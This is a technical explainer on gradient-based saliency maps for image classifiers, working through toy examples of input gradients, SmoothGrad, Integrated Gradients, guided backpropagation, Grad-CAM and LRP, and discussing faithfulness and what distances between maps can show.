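# Gradient-based saliency maps for image classifiers, and what the distances between them show

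## What a saliency map is and what it is meant to show

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, meant to show how much that pixel or region matters to an image classifier's output. People usually display it as a heat map laid over the image, bright where the scores are high. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts such maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. For example, developers routinely show them next to the output of systems that analyse mammograms. Jaheen (2026) notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that readers take a map that highlights the tumour as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

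People want saliency maps because neural networks are hard to interpret. In an older kind of statistical model, the inputs are quantities such as age, weight and heart rate, and simple arithmetic connects them to the output, so anyone can see how each input affected the result. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that a deep network's inputs are single pixels, which mean nothing on their own, and that its computation is too long to follow. Anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to extract one after training.

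### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph shows a horse and rider, with a line of text in the lower left corner that names the picture's source. At 224 by 224 pixels, a computer represents it as a grid of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel.

Researchers first developed saliency maps for convolutional networks, which pass a photograph's pixel values through a series of layers. The first layer holds small grids of weights, called filters, each perhaps three pixels wide and three high. The network slides each filter across the photograph, multiplying the weights by the pixel values underneath and adding up the results at every position. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the photograph resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network then sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and shrinks the map by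 pooling, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later layers repeat the process on the feature maps of earlier ones, so their filters can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a curve or curves that form something like a hoof. Training sets the weights by adjusting them on labelled photographs until the network's outputs fit the labels.

The last layers turn the final feature maps into one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If the network has only three classes and gives the photograph a logit of 5 for "horse", 2 for "car" and 1 for "dog", the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

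Together, the steps form one function from pixels to class scores, which Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes as differentiable. We can therefore calculate how fast a logit changes as a pixel value changes. Suppose that raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the "horse" logit from 5 to 5.002. The rate is 0.002 divided by 0.01, or 0.2. The input gradient is the full list of these rates, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to adjust the weights, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network, so nobody has to change the pixels one at a time. The rates describe the effect of tiny changes to this particular photograph, and they don't show how the logit would respond if someone painted out the whole horse.

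In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this gradient to compute a "class saliency map", which was meant to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. They used logits rather than probabilities. For a companion technique in the same paper, they explain this choice by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. In the example above, if the "car" logit drops from 2 to 0, the probability of "horse" rises from 93.6% to 97.6% while the "horse" logit stays the same.

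There are many other ways to make a saliency map. The most direct is to cover one patch of the image after another with a grey square and record how far the score falls, which requires no gradient. In an early experiment that Bau describes, the score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the patch with the dog's face.

### An older sense of the word

Vision scientists used the term "saliency map" before anyone applied it to classifiers, and they mean something else by it. Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017) explain in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* that this map records how conspicuous each place in a scene is, regardless of which feature makes it stand out. A yellow dot on a blue background can score as high as a still patch in a moving crowd. The standard model compares each location with its surroundings in colour, brightness, orientation and motion, then merges the comparisons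 into one map, which researchers use to predict where people will look. *Terms of debate*, a consensus paper on the vocabulary of visual distraction, proposes keeping the name "salience map" for this stimulus-driven kind and using "priority map" where the viewer's task or past experience also plays a part.

A conspicuity map in this sense doesn't involve a classifier. Each photograph has one such map, whereas a classifier yields a separate map for each class, such as "horse" or "car".

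What a classifier uses is easy to confuse with what stands out in an image, since the feature it ought to use often stands out too. In a study of mammograms, Jaheen trained three convolutional architectures to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and measured the ratio of saliency per pixel in the lesion to that in the rest of the breast. This ratio was lower in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. To test whether the classifiers or the images caused this, Jaheen built a second map without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of each mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out. Its ratio was also lower in dense breasts, by about a quarter. The images alone could therefore explain part of the gap but not all of it, since the ratio for maps made by covering patches was nearly 60% lower, before any adjustment for the kinds of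 lesion in each group. For the two gradient-based methods, the drop beyond that of the blur-based map was smaller and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies just as well to images. Plausibility is the degree to which a map matches what a person expects to matter. Faithfulness is the degree to which it marks what the classifier's output depends on, so a map can have either property without the other.

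The photograph of the horse comes from a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type that works from Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both had excellent accuracy on horses. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the source tag was. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" score fell markedly, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data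 but has nothing to do with the task. The map of the corner was faithful because it showed what the classifier relied on, even though it is absurd as an account of what makes something a horse.

A map that highlighted the horse and rider would have looked right to users of the Fisher vector classifier, but it would have been false. A similar error is a concern in medicine. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied seven saliency methods to a classifier of breast MRI scans, which was a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. Most of the methods that explain a particular class marked the lesion in malignant cases. The researchers then removed patches in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.512 for a random order, 0.336 for the two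 best methods and 0.447 for one of the weaker ones. Methods whose maps look about equally sensible can therefore differ considerably in how well they track the output. These averages include scans without lesions, so they don't show that any particular map is false.

An expert can't tell just by looking at a saliency map whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network actually used, because nobody has a correct answer to compare the map with. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes a picture of a dog beside a copy of the book. A network labels it "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and one popular method highlights only the book. The chapter says this makes no sense. The map is implausible to a human, but it could still be faithful, since the network may have used the book. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human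 judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so someone will find inputs on which any given method goes wrong, and calling the method "unfaithful" for that reason teaches very little.

### What "the model's reasoning" could mean

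Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. They then ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. People who compare saliency maps and speak of a difference in reasoning may be making any of four claims. Each claim is about a pair of decisions, made either by one classifier on two images or by two classifiers on the same image.

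1. Something about the two decisions differs.
2. The two decisions depend on different regions of the image.
3. The two decisions use different strategies.
4. The network, or pair of networks, computes the two decisions differently inside.

Claim 1 needs little argument. Most methods compute a map by a fixed procedure from an image, a network and a class, so if two maps differ, at least one of those inputs must differ too. Methods that add random noise don't guarantee this. The difference in inputs might be trivial, such as one image being a brighter copy of the other.

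Claim 2 is about what the output depends on. Establishing it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the image or the network, to see whether the output responds as predicted. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened and the neural network's stayed virtually unchanged, which settles claim 2 for that pair of decisions.

In claim 3, a strategy is a recurring way of reaching a class, so it shows up only over many images. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps by similarity and got four groups: horse and rider, wooden hurdles and other riding scenery, a source tag in upright pictures, and a source tag in wide ones. They count these as four strategies, but one could also count three, since the last two groups rest on the same shortcut and differ only in where the tag sits. The same strategy can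 therefore involve different regions. Two classifiers might also use the same region differently, for example if both depend on the horse's body, but one uses its outline and the other the texture of its coat. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) therefore defines similarity between classifiers by attributes such as shape and background instead of by location. It tests for similarity by altering one attribute, for instance by swapping in random backgrounds, and checking whether both classifiers still give the same predictions.

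The clearest illustration of claim 4 comes from networks that process numbers rather than images. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built small networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sort the list and check the result, while others look for duplicates by a counting argument. Sun and Toneva generated 600 networks from six hand-written designs, and every one was at least 96% accurate. Both approaches need all ten numbers, so a map that marked the relevant inputs would mark all ten either way and would not show whether a network sorts or counts. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This example shows that the assumption is false at the level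 of claim 4.

The claims are numbered by how much they imply about how the network works, but a later claim can hold without all the earlier ones. For example, sorting and counting satisfy claim 4 but not claim 2.

### Distances between maps

A map distance is a number saying how different two saliency maps are, under a stated measure and stated preprocessing. Divide three horse photographs into quarters and score the quarters in the order upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right, so that each map sums to one. Map A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and map B is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), both with the weight on horse and rider; map C is (0, 0, 1, 0), with everything on a tag in the corner. One simple measure adds up the absolute differences, quarter by quarter. From A to B that gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and from A to C it gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. A table of the distances between every pair in a set is a dissimilarity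 matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each map is identical to itself, and the matrix is symmetric because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Neuroscientists use such matrices for patterns of brain activity. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) treat the matrix as a signature, which lets them compare a brain with a computer model even though the two have no parts in common. The matrix does not record locations within the maps, so swapping the upper and lower halves of all three maps would leave every entry the same.

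A fourth photograph has its tag in the lower right corner, so its map, D, is (0, 0, 0, 1). The distance from C to D is 2, the same as the distance from A to C. But C and D come from the same shortcut, while A comes from a horse and C from a tag. If the maps are faithful, claim 2 holds for both pairs and claim 3 for only one, so we can't use the distance to distinguish the two cases.

The same problem arises in real comparisons, where the answer isn't known. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several vision networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Several of them predicted the ratings about equally well, but the maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly. The networks may depend on different parts of the pictures, or the maps may differ for reasons that have little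 to do with what drives the predictions. For any distance between saliency maps, we therefore need to ask which of the four claims it supports and what else it would take to establish the others.

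## How saliency maps are computed from gradients

What a distance between two saliency maps can show depends on what the scores in the maps measure, and that differs from method to method. A toy classifier with only two pixels makes the differences easy to calculate. Its logit is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5 x₂

As x₁ gets brighter, the logit rises by the same amount until x₁ reaches 1, after which x₁ has no further effect. The second pixel always adds half its value. At (2, 1) the logit is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, of which x₁ contributes 1. A small network with one ReLU can compute the function exactly, because min(x₁, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the x₁ term, also at x₁ = 2, to show where plain gradients go wrong.

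### The input gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier simple enough to need no explaining. If a logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(x) = w·x + b, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the input gradient:

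w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀

For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of the gradients for the three colour channels and use the largest as the score. This requires one forward and one backward pass, whereas covering patches of the image requires a forward pass for every patch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention that methods that alter the image piece by piece can take hours for a single image.

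In the two-pixel example, the gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0.5). The first pixel contributes two thirds of the logit but gets a saliency score of zero, because the function is flat in x₁ at x₁ = 2. This is called saturation, and much of the later work on gradient methods is aimed at avoiding it.

The zero is the correct derivative. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, from global attribution, which describes how much each feature contributed compared with a baseline. In their example, two investments, x₁ and x₂, produce capital C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂ after ten years. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the rates, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor originally put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the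 final capital and the second for $10,000. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. The input gradient is a local attribution, but people who look at a saliency map usually want a global one.

Drawing a map from the plain gradient still involves choosing whether to keep the signs and whether to cap extreme values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that dropping the signs gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes. They suspect this is because the sign in these photographs depends on context: a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is informative. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels tend to have far higher gradients than the rest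 and can leave an uncapped map almost entirely black.

### Gradient times input

The obvious next step is to multiply each rate by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Computing the product still takes one backward pass. According to Ancona and colleagues, the original aim was only to make the maps sharper. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how much of the output would disappear if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, and it gives the $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example.

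Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help with saturation. At (2, 1) the scores are (2 × 0, 1 × 0.5) = (0, 0.5), the same as before. It also makes the scores jump. At x₁ = 0.99 the first pixel scores 0.99, and at x₁ = 1.01 it scores 0, although the logit has barely moved. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same effect for a ReLU that switches on at an input of 10. Just below the threshold the input scores 0, and just above it the input scores slightly more than 10, offset by a score of −10 for the network's constant term. So two nearly identical images with nearly identical outputs can have maps that are far apart.

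Multiplying by the input also makes pixel values directly affect the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. Preprocessing determines which colour scores zero. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average from their training images, so zero represents the average colour for their network rather than black.

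### SmoothGrad

Input-gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network might really depend on those scattered pixels, but they suspect that the noise comes from largely meaningless fluctuations in the gradient over tiny distances. To check, they moved an image a very short way in a random direction, so that it looked the same to a person and the network still classified it correctly. The gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal along the way.

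Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute a gradient map, repeat this n times and average:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values. They saw little change beyond 50 samples, so the method takes about 50 backward passes. It also works on top of other methods, multiplying their computation by 50. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the results by eye, so they showed only that the maps look more coherent.

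SmoothGrad does little to correct for saturation unless the noise is large enough to move the input onto the sloping part of the function. Suppose pixel values in the toy example run from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that range, or 0.4. A noisy copy of x₁ = 2 falls below 1 only 0.6% of the time, so the expected map is (0.006, 0.5).

Another problem with the same example is that half of the noisy copies of x₁ are brighter than any real pixel could be, because 2 is the top of the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples. It puts their share as high as 12.6% and adapts the sampling to reduce it. Other refinements add noise elsewhere. NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights, and FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups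 all three methods together.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by looking at gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference image such as a black one, and runs in a straight line to the image x. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's gradient over the path and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

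IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the image.

For the toy classifier with baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (2α, α). The rate for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The rate for x₂ is 0.5 along the whole path, so x₂ scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The map is (1, 0.5), which sums to the full logit of 1.5. The jump at x₁ = 1 is also gone, since the first pixel scores 0.99 just below it and 1 just above.

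The integral can't be solved by hand for a real network, so the method approximates it by adding up gradients at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 backward passes usually bring the total to within 5% of the right value. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in output between image and baseline, and to take more steps if they don't. In the example, with five steps, x₁ gets a score of 0.8 and all the scores add up to 1.3, which fails the check. With 25 steps, x₁ gets 0.96 and the total is 1.46.

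The answer depends on the baseline, though. These are the scores for the same classifier at the same point, (2, 1), from four baselines:

| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each row is correct. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first pixel's effect on the logit is already at its maximum, so brightening it from 1 to 2 gives it an attribution of zero. With a baseline of (3, 2), the image is darker than the baseline, and the second pixel has lowered the logit. The absolute differences between the first and last maps add up to a distance of 2, although the image, network and class are the same. Any comparison of such maps must therefore hold the baseline fixed.

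There is no agreed way to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want one that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or pure noise. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly adjust a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and a map that used it as the baseline would pick up traces of the adjustment. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For white digits on a black background they use black, and for DNA sequences they either use the average frequencies of the four letters or average the results over many shuffled sequences. They also note that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of the black ball still can't score.

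The user must also choose which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as softmax probabilities, while Shrikumar and colleagues had argued in 2016 for using logits, the scores before the softmax. Suppose a probability is computed by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, to x₁ + x₂. At a baseline where both inputs are zero, the probability is 0.5. If only x₁ is 100, it gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, they get 0.25 each, even though each adds 100 to the sum, because the probability can't rise above 1. Logits avoid this problem, but a network's logits can all shift by the same amount without changing any probability.

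### Guided backpropagation

Another family of methods changes the backward pass itself. When backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it lets the gradient through if the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. An earlier technique by Zeiler and Fergus, the deconvolutional network or DeconvNet, ignores the ReLU's input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. Their fix, guided backpropagation, applies both conditions. For four ReLUs, the rules work out like this:

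| Input to the ReLU | Arriving gradient | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method needs only one backward pass and gives clean, detailed pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Discarding negative signals can remove a pixel that matters. For example, at the point (0.5, 1) in the toy classifier, where nothing is saturated, the true gradient is (1, 0.5). The network computes the first term as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), so increasing x₁ raises the logit by shrinking the ReLU output that is subtracted. The gradient arriving at that ReLU is −1, which guided backpropagation sets to zero, so the map is (0, 0.5).

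### Grad-CAM and why its maps are coarse

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, criticized guided backpropagation for a different reason. In a picture of a cat and a dog, its maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical. To get maps that change with the class, they stopped the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer.

Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map in that layer. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class's logit over all positions in the feature map, which gives each feature map a single weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

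αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each two cells by two, with values listed row by row from the upper left. The first map responds to hooves, with values (0, 3, 0, 1) and a weight of 0.5 for "horse". The second responds to wheels, with values (2, 0, 0, 4) and a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is (−0.5, 1.5, 0, −0.5), so after the ReLU only the upper right cell remains, with a score of 1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because regions with negative totals probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

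The maps are coarse because pooling has shrunk the feature maps by the time they reach this layer. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, they measure 14 by 14. The image has 224 pixels a side, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the map and blends neighbouring cells, which makes it look smooth, but its 50,176 pixels still come from only 196 separate scores. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because its filters respond to things like object parts and it still retains their location. In the deeper networks they tried, maps from earlier layers separated the classes much less well. Averaging the gradient also loses information. If a feature map's gradient is positive on the left of the image and equally negative on the right, its weight is zero and it drops out.

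Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map and comparing the box with the object's true location. The error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the input gradient. This result is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful.

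Guided Grad-CAM recovers some detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. This adds one full backward pass. In the image with a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat's stripes and ears but not the dog. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that Guided Grad-CAM can lose pixels in the same way as guided backpropagation, since it uses that map as a factor.

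### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels instead of measuring rates of change. LRP doesn't require the classifier to be differentiable, so it also works on older systems built from image patches. Lapuschkin and colleagues could therefore use it on both of their horse classifiers, and the maps they sorted into groups were LRP maps.

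LRP begins by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires that the total stay the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels)

Many different sets of scores can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give an example that divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign, so if the answer is "yes", even pixels that were evidence against it count as evidence for it.

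Their basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to signed contributions. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its share of j's relevance is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j plus its bias bⱼ, a constant that training sets. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The bias takes a share as well, which never reaches the pixels, so conservation holds only approximately unless someone redistributes it. When zⱼ is close to zero, the shares can become enormous. The ε-rule therefore adds a small number ε to the denominator, at the price of absorbing a little more relevance. The αβ-rule avoids the problem by treating positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that sum to one.

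In a ReLU network, the basic rule turns out to be gradient times input under another name. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues gave a proof that works backwards from the output. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is S and whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. For an active ReLU, zⱼ equals aⱼ, so the two cancel in the rule, and neuron i in the layer below receives

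Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ

Inactive ReLUs receive no relevance and pass back no gradient, so the methods agree there too. Repeating the argument layer by layer down to the pixels gives xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. This result requires ReLUs as the only nonlinearity (max-pooling is allowed if all the relevance goes to the largest input), biases included in the denominators, an ε small enough to ignore, and a starting relevance equal to the logit. If any of these conditions fails, the methods can give different maps. With sigmoids, for instance, Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule concentrated relevance on a few pixels and didn't produce meaningful maps.

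The toy network satisfies all the conditions. At (2, 1) its ReLU is off and contributes 0, x₂ contributes 0.5 and the bias contributes 1. The basic LRP rule divides the relevance of 1.5 in these amounts, so the map is (0, 0.5) and the bias keeps the remaining 1. Smilkov and colleagues list LRP among the methods that address saturation, but in this setting the basic rule doesn't reduce the problem at all.

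DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose in both papers, also passes scores back layer by layer, but it compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline image. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. With baseline (0, 0), the toy network's ReLU goes from 1 to 0, and x₁ gets its full score of 1. DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the baseline and one backward pass for the scores. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, its scores closely tracked those of Integrated Gradients on most networks.

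### The axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties that they think any such method should have. They turned to axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, the method, the network or the altered images could have caused a bad map.

Completeness means that the scores add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. Sensitivity means that if the image and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score isn't zero. The input gradient violates sensitivity because it gives x₁ a score of zero even though the logit is 1.5 at (2, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 1). A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

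Implementation invariance says that two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same scores, however they are built. We can test this by building the toy classifier in two ways:

- Network A: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.5 x₂
- Network B: x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 0.5 x₂

A and B compute the same function. At (2, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.5) for both, and the input gradient gives (0, 0.5) for both. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0.5) for A and (1, 0.5) for B, because in B it discards the negative signal that would have cancelled the direct effect of x₁. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), following Sundararajan and colleagues, lists LRP and DeepLIFT among the methods that break the axiom. For LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, whether it does depends on whether the denominators include the biases. If they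 do, the rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function, and both networks get (0, 0.5). If they don't, A gets (0, 1.5) and B gets (1, 0.5), though both maps sum to 1.5.

If we also require linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores), the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are those that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives the same score to two interchangeable pixels with equal values.

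The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, since all four rows of the table above satisfy every axiom. They also don't determine how to share credit between pixels that work together. For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order in which the pixels could be switched on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

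For the same function, no set of scores can predict the effect of every deletion. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, as does setting x₂ or both to zero. To predict all three effects, each pixel would need a score of 1, but the two scores would also have to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and covering one pixel at a time, predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels only if the network behaves linearly. A complete map can therefore be wrong about the effect of deleting a particular region.

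Implementation invariance also means that if one of Sun and Toneva's sorting networks agreed with a counting network on every input, Integrated Gradients would give both the same map, so the distance between the maps would be zero. Guided backpropagation can distinguish networks A and B, but the distance then reflects how the networks are wired rather than what their outputs depend on. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

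### Gradient methods in 2026

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods which search directly for the image regions that matter now outperform gradient methods on tests that hide or reveal parts of an image and measure the response. The older methods in their comparison include the plain input gradient and a version of Integrated Gradients. They criticize gradient methods for requiring access to the network's internals and for not directly measuring how an image region affects the output.

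Searching takes a lot of computation. The standard greedy version divides the image into regions, tries each one, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats with the rest. With the 64 regions that Gu and colleagues use, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, compared with a single backward pass for the input gradient. Greedy search can also miss regions that may matter only in combination, the kind of interaction that min(x₁, x₂) illustrates. To address this, Gu and colleagues' own method, TRACE, samples many sets of a fixed number of regions and gradually concentrates on the sets that score well. It still needs a baseline image to fill the hidden regions.

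## Why a gradient can differ from what drives the decision

Saturation is one of several reasons a correctly computed gradient can fail to show what a classifier's decision depends on. The logit may contain terms that do not affect the decision, and the function may behave differently a short distance from the image. Some methods also alter the gradient so much that the map shows something else.

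### Changing the logits without changing the classifier

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount g to all of them changes nothing:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add any function of the image, g(x), to every logit without changing the probabilities, but this adds the gradient of g to every class's map.

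Suppose a classifier with two classes has the logits x₁ and 0. The map for the first class is (1, 0). Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits changes them to x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. At x₁ = 1, the probability of the first class is 73.1% before and after the change, whatever the value of x₂. But the map becomes (1, 5), so its brightest pixel is x₂, which has no effect on the probabilities. The cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 for maps that point in the same direction and 0 for maps at right angles, is 1/√26, or about 0.20. A large enough coefficient on x₂ would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.

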